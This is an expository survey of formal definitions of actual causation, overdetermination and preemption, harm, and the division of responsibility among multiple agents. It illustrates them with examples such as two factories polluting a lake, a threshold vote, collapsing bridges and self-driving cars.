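The bottle breaks at step 3. Either child's throw would have broken it even if the other had waited, so there are two smallest sufficient sets and two chains. Suzy's last throw could break the bottle only if she was holding a stone and had already thrown once. Her first throw made that condition true, and she could throw then only because she had picked up her stones. Billy only needed to be holding his stone, which he picked up at step 1.

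A chain can also contain moves by both children. If the outcome is "the bottle is broken and Suzy has thrown at least once", one chain consists of Suzy's pick-up and first throw, and Billy's pick-up and throw.

In a second history, both children pick up their stones at step 0, Suzy throws at steps 1 and 2, and Billy throws at step 3. The bottle is already broken when he throws, so his throw is in no chain. (The 2025 paper's rule for "broken" leaves out persistence, so the bottle would become whole again after a step without a sufficient throw. Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, a master's thesis, corrects the rule.)

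The account also gives the usual verdicts on the two factories. It has no exogenous events, so the modeller has to write rules for the lake and the village. Under these rules, untreated waste takes the lake over the threshold in the next tick, and the village is left without water one tick after that. If both factories start together, each has its own chain. If the speaker factory starts first, the lake crosses the threshold in the tick when the medicine factory starts. It would have crossed even if the medicine factory had waited, so only the speaker factory is a cause.

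The electrical circuit is still a problem. Closing switch 2 was a cause of the shock in some orders of single actions, but it never is with joint moves, because at least one switch is closed in every state.

### Moves that work against each other

Karimian and colleagues note that their rules can describe moves that interfere with one another, but their test for causes can give odd results in such cases. Suppose that in one tick Billy throws his stone, a guard raises a shield in front of the bottle, and a third person knocks the shield aside. The bottle breaks. Billy's throw is sufficient by itself, because replacing the other two moves with "wait" removes both the shield and the move that knocked it aside. The method therefore does not count the third person's move as a cause, even though it passes the ordinary but-for test, since the bottle would have survived without it.

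Keeping the later ticks unchanged can also make an irrelevant action part of the cause. Suppose Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle in the same tick in which Billy picks up his stone, and Billy then throws it at the broken glass. If we replace his pick-up with "wait", his later throw becomes illegal because he has no stone. The imagined history is then impossible, so Suzy's throw does not count as sufficient alone. The smallest sufficient set therefore includes Billy's pick-up, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

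Later ticks also matter when everything remains legal. Suppose two people each switch on a lamp in a dark room in the same tick, and the outcome is that the room is lit. There are two chains, one from each person's move. If someone switches off the first lamp a step later, the room stays lit, but the first person's move is no longer enough to keep it lit until the end of the history, so that chain disappears. This is a sensible verdict about why the room is lit now, but it contradicts the paper's theorem that these chains persist for as long as the outcome remains true.

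### What the no-overdetermination theorem proves

The "No Over-Determination" theorem applies to two chains for the same outcome that are identical after their first tick. If the first ticks occur at the same step, either they are the same or neither one's moves are a subset of the other's. For example, the method cannot list "Suzy throws" as one cause and "Suzy and Billy both throw" as another. The theorem follows almost directly from keeping only the smallest sufficient sets.

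The theorem doesn't apply to the two chains in the bottle example, which differ at every step. In a separate result, Karimian and colleagues show that no chain in this example ends with both throws. Neither result reduces the number of chains to one or determines whether Suzy and Billy are responsible individually, jointly or not at all.

In the thesis, Karimian also defines when a group is causally responsible for an outcome: every member must have contributed a move other than waiting to the same complete chain, meaning one traced as far back as the search can go. In the main example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison into a drink, and a waiter serves it. Both poisonings belong to one complete chain, so the killers are causally responsible as a group. In the bottle example, Suzy and Billy are each causally responsible, but not as a group.

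This distinguishes two half doses from two full ones, which the list of causes from Sarmiento and colleagues' program does not. But it would be awkward for a court that wanted to hold both factories jointly liable for the village's water, because each factory would be causally responsible for the loss while the two as a group would not. Karimian leaves open how the members of a responsible group should share the blame, and treats having been able to prevent the outcome as a separate, strategic kind of responsibility.

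### A vote with one to spare

What the method counts is clearer in the example of ten voters, where seven vote yes and six yes votes are needed. Removing any one of the seven yes votes leaves a smallest sufficient set of six, so there are seven such sets, and each yes-voter belongs to six of them.

Karimian and colleagues cite Halpern's *Actual Causality* for the claim that only sets of six should count as causes, but the modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives a different answer for this vote. If one yes-voter changed sides, the remaining six would still be enough, so two have to change to alter the result. The causes are therefore the 21 possible pairs of yes-voters. Under the original and updated definitions, each yes vote is a cause by itself, because one may suppose that one of the other six voted no.

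In an 11–0 vote, which Halpern has used as an example, the modified definition does give sets of six, because six of the eleven voters would have to change sides to bring the yes total below six. This may explain the citation, but the agreement is a coincidence. Six yes votes are enough to win, while *y* − 5 of *y* yes votes must change to reverse the result, and these numbers are equal only when *y* is 11.

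| Yes votes (six needed) | Smallest sets that were enough | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 set of six | 6 single votes |
| 7 | 7 sets of six | 21 sets of two |
| 8 | 28 sets of six | 56 sets of three |
| 11 | 462 sets of six | 462 sets of six |

The thesis repeats the attribution for a vote in which eight of eleven people vote yes, where the modified definition gives sets of three.

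Either method is defensible, since one identifies sets of voters whose votes were enough to win and the other identifies sets whose votes could have changed the result. Under both methods, every yes-voter appears in at least one set and no-voters appear in none, so an agent that only needs to know who contributed can use either. The choice matters when something depends on which groups are identified. Under the thesis's definition of group responsibility, any six of the seven yes-voters are causally responsible together, but the full group of seven is not.

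The count also depends on the voting rule. Here the candidate needs six yes votes, however many people vote no. Suppose the candidate instead needed only more yes votes than no votes. As with the shield, the test of sufficiency would remove the opposition too. Replacing moves with "wait" would remove the three no votes along with six of the yes votes, and the one remaining yes vote would be enough to win. There would then be seven sets of one voter each, although no single vote could have beaten the three no votes actually cast.

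### The claim to be first

Sarmiento and colleagues published an action language and a definition of actual cause in 2022 that allow simultaneous moves by several agents, and the two factories starting together are one of their main examples. Karimian and colleagues do not cite this work in their 2025 paper, and write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first account of actual causes in a formal theory of action to allow such moves. Their claim may still be true of the situation calculus in particular.

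Joint moves mainly improve how a modeller can describe joint effects. In the 2022 language, simultaneous events have only their separate effects, so the vault with two keys needed extra events. With joint moves, the modeller needs only one rule, that the vault opens if both guards turn their keys in the same tick. Both key turns then belong to one smallest sufficient set.

Rules for joint moves can also handle conflicts. If one robot pushes a door open while another pushes it shut, a rule can leave the door where it is, and both pushes remain in the history. The 2022 language cannot do this directly. Rules can also make a move's effect depend on the state, which is how Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle when her first did not.

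Writing such rules can take more work, because the modeller has to decide what each joint move does, and ten agents with two moves each have 1,024 possible joint moves. Karimian and colleagues point out that in many domains moves do not interfere, so their separate effects can be added together, as in the 2022 language. Sarmiento and colleagues also include exogenous events and provide a working program, whereas the 2025 paper gives definitions and proof sketches but no implementation.

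### From causal models to games

Karimian and colleagues start from a theory of action, whereas Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, start from a structural equation model and encode it as a game in which each move sets one variable, in a fixed order. Their notion of causal responsibility in these games matches but-for causes exactly, so it has the same trouble with preemption as the but-for test. When Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's throw is not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, but *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that their measure gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each.

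Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use a concurrent game structure instead. This is a graph of states in which every agent chooses a move, and the combination of moves determines the next state. They divide the causal model's variables into those that agents control and those that belong to the environment. An agent's possible moves are the values of its variable, and making a move means intervening to set the variable to that value. Agents whose variables are at the same level of the model move at the same time, and agents whose variables depend on those choices move later.

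In one example, a distracted driver is heading toward an obstacle. The driver and the car's obstacle detector choose first, at the same time, which gives four combinations. The driving assistant then decides whether to brake, so there are eight possible endings. If all three follow the model's equations, the driver keeps going, the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. If the detector stays silent and the others still follow their equations, the car crashes. It also crashes if only the assistant departs from its equation. The signal and the braking are therefore each a but-for cause of the car's safety.

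Kerkhove and colleagues generalise from this. If a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group had a strategy that would have avoided it, provided everyone else followed the equations. In the vote, any two of the seven yes-voters could have reversed the result. For other causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, one also has to hold some variables at their actual values. If agents control all of those variables, the group must also include those agents. Otherwise, one has to fix the variables before building the game.

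The paper states these results as "if and only if", but the converse does not hold in general, and the proofs do not check that a cause contains nothing superfluous. For example, three yes-voters also have a strategy to reverse the vote, although only pairs are causes. Restricting the results to the smallest groups with a strategy does not solve this. When the speaker factory starts first, neither factory could have saved the village's water alone, so the smallest such group contains both, but only the speaker factory is a cause under the modified definition. A game gives that verdict only if one first holds fixed the fact that the medicine waste did not take the lake over the threshold. Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that their result cannot be used to find causes in such cases, because one would already have to know which variables to hold fixed.

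In their construction, the structure of the equations determines which choices are simultaneous, regardless of when the agents acted. In the village story, neither factory's decision depends on the other's, so both factories choose in the first round even if one started hours earlier. The games for the simultaneous and sequential versions offer the same choices, and in both, the village keeps its water only if neither factory starts. The modeller may also put independent agents in separate rounds, as long as no variable comes after one that depends on it. Kerkhove and colleagues say their results hold for every such order.

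## Sorting overdetermined cases, and how the model decides the sort

Kerkhove and colleagues' games cannot show whether the village's loss was a case of preemption or duplication. In their 2025 paper on transition systems, Sarmiento and colleagues classify such cases formally. They first test whether two acts overdetermine an outcome, and then sort the case by the route each act took to it.

### Four runs

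The model is a graph of states, with arrows labeled by sets of events. A policy specifies which events occur in each state at each step, including states that the actual run never reached. In the simplest policy, everyone follows a fixed plan, and a planned event occurs if its precondition holds. One can then delete an act and compute what would have happened without it.

Two acts directly overdetermine an outcome event at step *t* if four things are true:

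- The outcome occurs at *t* in the actual run.
- It still occurs at *t* without the first act.
- It still occurs at *t* without the second act.
- It does not occur at *t* without both.

The table shows when the water plant first fails in each run of the village story.

| Run | Simultaneous version | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|
| both factories start | step 2 | step 2 |
| without the medicine factory | step 2 | step 2 |
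| without the speaker factory | step 2 | step 3 |
| without both | never | never |

The simultaneous version passes the test, but the sequential version does not. Two half doses of poison also fail, unlike two full doses, because removing either half dose saves the victim.

Testing one pair takes four runs, so the time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Testing every pair takes time proportional, at worst, to the number of steps times the square of the number of events. If the actual run contains 100 events, testing every pair takes at most 5,051 runs: the original, 100 with one event deleted and 4,950 with two. This is far less work than searching every set of variables to hold fixed, but the test doesn't identify the causes.

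The test applies only when deleting an act changes nothing else in the same step. If a driver must turn either left or right, deleting the right turn forces a left turn. Sarmiento and colleagues leave out such cases but suggest handling them with policies that rank the alternatives.

### Six types

To sort a case that passes, one compares causal paths. A causal path is a chain of events in which each event helps trigger the next, and the last helps trigger the outcome. Sarmiento and colleagues assume that each act has exactly one path to the outcome when the other act is absent. At least one of these paths remains in the actual run, and they call it the first path.

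If something interrupts the second path, the case is preemption. It is early preemption if the interruption comes from an event on the first path, and late preemption if it comes from the outcome itself. If both paths run to the end, the type depends on whether they satisfy the outcome's precondition through the same facts and whether they finish in the same step.

| Type | Second path interrupted? | Same facts? | Finish together? | Example |
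|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | by the first path | – | – | One assassin poisons a desert traveller's canteen, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. |
| Late preemption | by the outcome | – | – | A fire burns down a house just before a second fire arrives. |
| Synchronous duplicative | no | no | yes | With the power on, two people close parallel switches at the same moment. |
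| Asynchronous duplicative | no | no | no | Two people close parallel switches one after the other, and then someone turns on the power. |
| Symmetric | no | yes | yes | Two assassins each pour a lethal dose into the same drink. |
| Trumping | no | yes | no | A bridge collapses and blocks a river, then a second bridge collapses, and a boat has to stop. |

Sarmiento and colleagues went through all thirteen ways two time intervals can be related, such as overlapping or one containing the other. They found that when both paths run to the end, the only timing that affects the type is whether they finish in the same step.

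Trumping is the most disputed of the six. Sarmiento and colleagues quote the philosophers Hall and Paul, who think supposed cases of trumping are symmetric overdetermination or late preemption "in disguise". Hitchcock considers trumping a kind of overdetermination in the narrow sense, not a kind of preemption. The 2025 definition is closer to Hitchcock's view but makes trumping a separate type.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defined overdetermining and preempted causes formally for structural equation models, although Sarmiento and colleagues knew only of natural-language definitions of these categories. He defines an overdetermining cause as one that counts as a cause under a given theory of causation but fails the but-for test. A preempted cause does not count as a cause under that theory, but would have passed the but-for test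 if some of the causes that do count had been different. Dyrkolbotn does not distinguish early from late preemption or define trumping, so Sarmiento and colleagues' finer classification still appears to be new.

### Two bridges and an execution

The bridge example can belong to five of the six types, depending on how the modeller describes what stops the boat. Suppose both bridges collapse before the boat reaches bridge A, the first on its route. If they collapse at different times, assume A collapses before the other. The table gives the type under each description and the events that would count as causes under the 2022 NESS definition.

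| The boat stops if | Bridges collapse at different times | Bridges collapse together |
|---|---|---|
| there is an obstacle just ahead | late preemption: A | late preemption: A |
| the river is blocked at A or blocked at B | asynchronous duplicative: A and B | synchronous duplicative: A and B |
| the river is blocked | trumping: A | symmetric: A and B |

All three descriptions are reasonable, yet whether the collapse of bridge B was a cause depends on which one the modeller chose.

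The lower left cell needs a qualification. Under Sarmiento and colleagues' 2022 definition, an event has no actual effect on a fluent that already has the value the event would give it, so the second collapse causes nothing. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a language with this rule cannot represent trumping, and says that such cases become early preemption. But early preemption requires the first path to make some precondition on the second path false. In this example, bridge B collapses as it would have anyway, so no precondition has become false, and on a strict reading the case has no type.

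The type can also depend on which event in a chain one treats as the outcome. In the simultaneous version of the village story, the water plant fails because the lake is above the threshold, and both factories contribute to that same fact, so the case is symmetric. If the outcome is instead the discharge, the speaker waste satisfies the condition for discharge in one way, and the medicine waste and the broken treatment plant satisfy it in another, so the case is synchronous duplicative.

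For the execution, Sarmiento and colleagues simplify their electrical circuit to two parallel switches. Suppose the power is on, one person closes the first switch at step 1, and another closes the second at step 2. The current flows at step 2 and kills the victim. If the model allows an electrocution only while the victim is alive, the death prevents the second switch from contributing, and the case is late preemption. Without that condition, the current keeps flowing and also passes through the second switch at step 3, which makes this an asynchronous duplicative case.

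In the model without the condition, the 2022 definition counts the second person as a cause of the electrocution at step 3, but not of the death, which has already happened. An investigator who asks about the electrocution instead of the death could therefore wrongly blame the second person for the death.

Legal theorists have discussed whether it helps the NESS test to add the condition that the victim was alive. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern agrees that this fact is critical for causality, but does not see how it helps the test under the most obvious definitions of "sufficient". It does help in an action language, because the victim's death makes the condition false for any process that arrives later.

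The type of case can also depend on the model's level of detail. Suppose one assassin poisons a drink, and another shoots the victim before the poison takes effect. In a coarse model, death cuts off the poisoning, so this is late preemption. In a more detailed model, bleeding from the gunshot might stop the poison from spreading through the body, which would make it early preemption. The poisoning isn't a cause of death in either model, so in this example the level of detail changes only the type of preemption.

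### When someone else wrote the model

An agent that receives its model from someone else also receives these choices. Suppose each bridge's owner has an agent investigating why the boat stopped. One agent's model has a single fluent for "the river is blocked", and the other's has a separate fluent for each bridge. Both agents apply the 2022 definition correctly to accurate records, but they disagree about whether bridge B was a cause. More evidence about when the bridges fell won't settle the disagreement.

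Before relying on such a verdict, the agent or its operator should therefore check three choices in the model:

- Do different routes to the outcome have separate fluents?
- Does the outcome make its own precondition false?
- Can an event count as a cause of something that was already true?

If a reasonable change to any of these changes the verdict, the agent should report that.

Dyrkolbotn proposes a default for doubtful cases, the principle of presumption. A theory may treat an apparent cause as preempted only if the model contains independent evidence that something blocked it. For Billy's late throw, the evidence is that his rock did not hit the bottle. Likewise, to treat the medicine factory as preempted in the sequential version, a modeller has to represent how the speaker waste forestalled it. The drawback is that in a crude model, both factories will count as causes even when one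 of them started too late.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition violates the principle. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, the definition does not count Jane as part of a cause, although nothing shows that Julie's dose blocked hers. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause. The four-run test does not settle Jane's status either, because Bob would have lived without Julie's dose, so the case fails the test and has no type.

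### The same step in every run

The test requires the outcome to occur at the same step in all three runs that contain it. The sequential version of the village story does not pass because, without the speaker factory, the plant fails at step 3 instead of step 2. The test therefore finds no overdetermination in the story, which the same group used in 2022 as its main example of preemption.

Late preemption seems impossible under this definition. Every event on the second path must occur before step *t*, because the path would have produced the outcome at *t*. But the outcome at *t* can only interrupt events that come after it. The 2025 paper's illustration has this problem. The last event on the second path occurs in the same step as the electrocution, so without the first path the electrocution would have come at least one step later. Likewise, if bridge A had stood, the boat would have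 stopped later, at bridge B.

Early preemption can count as overdetermination, but only if the preempted cause would have produced the effect when the actual cause did. The desert traveller's death, for example, counts only if the poison would have killed him at the same time step as thirst did.

(If one counts the repeats of exogenous events, the water plant "fails" again at step 3 in the sequential version, and that repeat does pass the test. But the village lost its water through the first failure.)

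One repair is to ask whether the outcome has occurred by a deadline. With a deadline of step 3, the sequential version passes, since the plant has failed by then if either factory starts. The definition of a causal path would need the same change. Someone also has to choose the deadline, and a distant one classifies too many cases as overdetermined. If it is thirty years away, a murder and an infection that would have killed the victim decades later overdetermine his death.

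### More than two acts

If three factories each release enough waste to close the water plant, the village still loses its water when any two are removed, because the third remains. No pair passes the direct test, although the harm is more overdetermined than with two factories.

Sarmiento and colleagues therefore add an indirect version. Two acts indirectly overdetermine an outcome if deleting some set of other events makes them pass the direct test. With three factories, this means deleting the third and testing the other two. In the vote that needs six yes votes, every pair of yes-voters passes directly if seven people vote yes. If eight do, a pair passes only after another yes vote is deleted.

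The result about computing time covers only the direct test. A program that applies the indirect version may have to try many sets of events, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional event.

As stated, the indirect version is also too permissive. Suppose the speaker factory pollutes the lake while someone closes a barrier that holds back the waste of two other factories. Deleting both the speaker factory's start and the closing of the barrier makes the two other factories pass the test, even though none of their waste reached the lake. The original Halpern–Pearl definition had a similar flaw, since under it loading an unfired gun counted as a cause of death.

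The classification covers only pairs of acts that each have one path to the harm. Suppose starting the medicine factory shuts one of the speaker factory's two waste pipes, while the other pipe discharges at the same time as the medicine factory. The speaker factory is then preempted along one path and duplicates the harm along the other. Sarmiento and colleagues leave open whether such a case belongs to both types or whether one type takes priority.

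### Proving a property

Researchers usually defend a definition of actual causation by comparing its verdicts with intuitions about examples. According to *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), a key challenge for the field is that nobody can show such a definition is intuitively sound, except perhaps through examples. By classifying cases formally, researchers can prove which acts a definition will count as causes in every case of a given type.

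Sarmiento and colleagues call this property sensitivity. A definition is sensitive to preemption if it always counts the first act as a cause and never the second, and sensitive to duplicative and symmetric overdetermination if it always counts both acts as causes. They set no requirement for trumping.

They state that the 2022 NESS definition is sensitive in both ways, and give the detailed proofs in supplementary material. They present this as a reply to Liepiņa and colleagues, who had argued that the NESS test cannot deal with preemption because it misses the structure and order of events. The reply is that the fault lies mainly in the formalism, not in the test.

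For late preemption, the result seems to be empty, since no case of that type can pass the four-run test. A broader problem is that a case's type depends on its causal paths, which depend on the definition of causation being assessed. Suppose a definition counts only the speaker factory as a cause when both factories start together. Under that definition, the medicine factory has no path to the harm, so the case is not duplication, and the definition's failure to count both factories doesn't make it insensitive. More generally, any definition under which causes chain together is almost automatically sensitive.

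The paper's other explanation of the difference avoids this problem. The second path is present if all of its events occurred in the actual run, and absent otherwise. Under that rule, a definition that overlooks the medicine factory does fail.

Sarmiento and colleagues plan to assess two rival accounts of actions and change, one by LeBlanc and one by Batusov and Soutchanski. Batusov and Soutchanski's definition would probably fail on duplication, because when two acts are simultaneous, it counts only the one the modeller lists first as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues are also working on a translation into structural equations, which would let them test the Halpern–Pearl definitions. The result for the modified Halpern–Pearl definition will depend on whether part of a cause counts as a cause.

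More recent definitions are untested too. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, also avoids relying on intuitions about examples, which he calls "often subjective". He derives his definition from how actual causation can help in communicating and learning a causal model. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, claim that no earlier definition for structural causal models handles both preemption and switches, and propose one intended to do so. Sensitivity would test only the preemption part of that claim, because a case like the railway switch involves one act and two tracks, so it fits none of the six types.

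## Harm and shares of responsibility

Even after we know which factory cut off the village's water, we still have to determine whether that factory harmed the villagers and how much of the loss it should be responsible for. An agent with a rule against harming people needs a definition of harm as well as one of causation. A court that divides damages must assign each defendant a share, and Wright would keep that division out of the causal inquiry.

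### Comparing the outcome with a default action

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Since 80 per cent survive under either treatment, a program that compares only survival rates would rank them equally. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, say that doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived.

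They define the harm of an action as the amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken a default action instead:

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the actual action, ā the default action, x the context, y the actual outcome and U the person's utility. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have had, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" prevents cases in which the default would have been worse from cancelling the harm.

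If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of its patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. An agent that subtracts a multiple of expected harm from expected utility will therefore choose treatment 1.

The right default depends on the question. If a bystander with no duty to a patient walks past and the patient dies, the default is to do nothing, so the bystander did no harm. For a doctor who ignores guidelines that require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, so the same inaction does a positive amount of harm.

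Like the but-for test, this measure has trouble with preemption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, Bob would have lost them anyway, so the formula gives Alice's theft a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues therefore add a version that counts only harm along chosen causal paths. In this example, it removes Alice's theft but keeps Eve's behavior as it was when the theft took place. Bob then keeps his clubs, so the "direct harm" of Alice's theft is 1.

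The same analysis applies to the factories when the speaker factory starts first. Let the villagers' utility be 1 with water and 0 without, ignore the one-step delay, and let each factory's default be not to start. The speaker factory's total harm is 0, because the medicine waste would have polluted the lake anyway. Its direct harm is 1 if one ignores the path by which the speaker waste forestalled the medicine waste.

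When the factories start together, each factory's harm is 0 whichever paths one chooses, because neither factory affects what the other's waste does. The harm becomes 1 only if one treats the two starts as a single action whose default is that neither factory starts. Richens and colleagues focus on one agent performing one action, although they say their definitions extend to several agents.

### Requiring a cause

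Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being that the person could expect. An act harms someone if it satisfies two clauses:

- **H1:** The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- **H2:** For some alternative act and some better outcome, doing the actual act rather than the alternative was an actual cause of the actual outcome rather than the better one.

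"Strict harm" adds a third clause, H3, which requires that the actual outcome be no better for the person than what would have followed from the alternative with nothing held fixed.

Beckers and colleagues use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of causation. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom rebels were about to massacre. The refugees would have died either way, yet most people would say the drone harmed them. The definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. If we then remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them. By the same reasoning, the speaker factory harmed the village when it started first.

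If the factories start together, the cause under this definition is the pair of starts, so the pair harms the village but neither start does so alone. A rule against each agent harming anyone would then forbid something that no single agent does. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account works with other definitions of causation. Under the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, each factory's start is a harm by itself. A designer who wants the rule to bind each agent separately has a good reason to use that definition.

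| Account of harm | Speaker factory starts first | Both start together |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | speaker factory 1, medicine factory 0 | 0 for each |
| Beckers and colleagues, modified definition | speaker factory harms | only the pair harms |
| Beckers and colleagues, updated definition | speaker factory harms | each factory harms |

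Strict harm matters when an act prevents something worse. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, Bob's self-driving car is on course to hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him slightly. Holding fixed that it did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt if it had not steered into the fence, so the car harmed him. But it did not strictly harm him, because he would have been injured more if it had done nothing.

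Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. This adds a third option to the model, and compared with that option the car did strictly harm him. The disagreement is therefore about which options belong in the model, which the definition doesn't settle.

### The dispute between the two accounts

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent who takes the default can never do harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines may still give a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's harm is 0, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is comparing it with no treatment, so no treatment should be the default.

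Beckers and colleagues also object that the freedom to choose causal paths lets a modeller get whatever verdict they want. Richens and colleagues accept this freedom and defend it with two examples. In one, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The equations are the same in both, but people tend to say that Alice harmed Bob in the theft and not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues conclude that the theft should be judged by direct harm and the shooting by total harm.

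Under the account of Beckers and colleagues, both stories involve harm but not strict harm. Someone still has to decide whether harm or strict harm matters in each story, so the account does not entirely remove the modeller's choice.

The most serious counterexample to the causal account concerns an officer whose soldier is drowning. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching the river. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot dead. If the officer had swum out, and we hold fixed that the sharpshooter watching for a rescue did not fire, the soldier would have lived. On the causal account, the officer's decision therefore caused the death and harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died either way.

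This case has the same structure as the railway switch, with sharpshooters in place of tracks. H3 does not remove the verdict, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had attempted the rescue. Ranking situations by how normal they are might remove it, as it does for the switch.

(Richens and colleagues say that strict harm is essentially their own measure with the largest value taken over all default actions and a cut-off added. That fails for preemption. The drone strictly harmed the refugees, but with "do not bomb" as the default its total harm is 0.)

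In a further counterexample, Alice keeps her golf clubs, which she has no duty to give to Bob. Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared if he had been holding a club. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed him too, since he would have been safe with a club. A default utility belongs to the outcome, so it can't be used to represent a duty to Bob that Eve had and Alice did not. Default actions can be used to represent this difference because each agent has its own.

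### Degrees and shares

Neither account includes a rule for dividing one harm among several agents. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility for this purpose. An act that is not a cause has degree 0, and a cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the act. If both factories start together, the outcome would depend on either one only if the other were removed, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2.

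The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead divides a total among the agents. If the agents join a group one at a time in random order, each agent's share is the average amount by which its arrival increases the group's value. Here a group has value 1 if its members' acts would be enough for the outcome on their own, and 0 otherwise. With two factories that are each sufficient, whichever arrives first raises the value from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. With seven yes votes and six needed, the sixth voter to arrive raises the value, and each voter is sixth in one-seventh of the orders, so each gets 1/7.

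| Case | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factories start together | 0 each | 1/2 each, total 1 | 1/2 each, total 1 |
| Seven yes votes, six needed | 0 each | 1/2 each, total 3½ | 1/7 each, total 1 |
| Two half doses of poison | 1 each | 1 each, total 2 | 1/2 each, total 1 |
| Speaker factory starts first | 0 each | speaker 1, medicine 0 | 1/2 each, total 1 |

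A but-for score of 1 means that the act alone decided the outcome. The degree of responsibility measures how close the act came to being decisive. It is not a share, so the degrees need not add up to 1, and they do for the two factories only by coincidence. With eight yes votes, each yes voter's degree falls to 1/3, because two others would have to change sides before that voter's own vote became decisive.

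Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole group, so they suit dividing a fixed sum such as damages. Parfit, who rejected fixed shares of responsibility, would not have accepted Shapley values as measures of blame. They also do not distinguish two poisoners who each give half a lethal dose from two who each give a full one, because each poisoner gets 1/2 in either case.

The last row of the table shows a worse problem. In the sequential version, the speaker factory has degree 1 because the medicine waste did not in fact take the lake over the threshold, and holding that fixed requires no change to the actual situation. The Shapley value depends only on what each group could have brought about, so it gives half the responsibility to the medicine factory, which caused none of the harm. To divide damages in such a case, one should first remove the agents who were not causes.

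### Shares when outcomes are uncertain

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to games in which agents move at the same time and chance affects the result. A strategy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent bears responsibility for an outcome if some group's strategies guarantee the outcome when combined with the agent's strategy, but not on their own. Mu and Najib adapt this condition from the NESS test.

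One measure of an agent's responsibility for an outcome uses a value for each group of agents. This value is the probability of the outcome when the group's members keep to their strategies and everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. If they had braked, car 1 would have stopped with probability 0.8 and car 2 with probability 0.4.

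| Cars that keep to not braking | Best the others can do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| both | – | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| neither | both brake | 0.12 |

Car 1's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. Car 1's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because there would have been a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for that part. If both cars brake and crash anyway, each has a share of 0.

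When two agents act simultaneously and each act is certain to suffice for the outcome, the group values are 1 for either agent alone, 1 for both and 0 for neither. Each agent's share of responsibility is therefore ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/2. The yes-or-no condition also holds for each agent, because either agent's strategy alone guarantees the outcome. Mu and Najib's account thus avoids the but-for test's result that each agent has zero responsibility.

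The yes-or-no condition, however, is sensitive to small changes in probability. Suppose two cars that don't brake miss each other one time in a hundred. Then no group's strategies guarantee a crash, so neither car is responsible under that condition, even though their numerical shares of responsibility hardly change. A designer who uses this account should therefore rely on the shares.

The shares also depend on the agents' strategies, not on what actually happened. Suppose the speaker factory starts first and the state records the time step. If the outcome is "the village has no water by step 4", each factory's strategy guarantees it, so each gets a share of 1/2. If the outcome is "no water by step 3", the speaker factory gets 1 and the medicine factory gets 0. As with the test for overdetermination, the result for a preempted agent depends on a deadline that someone has to choose.

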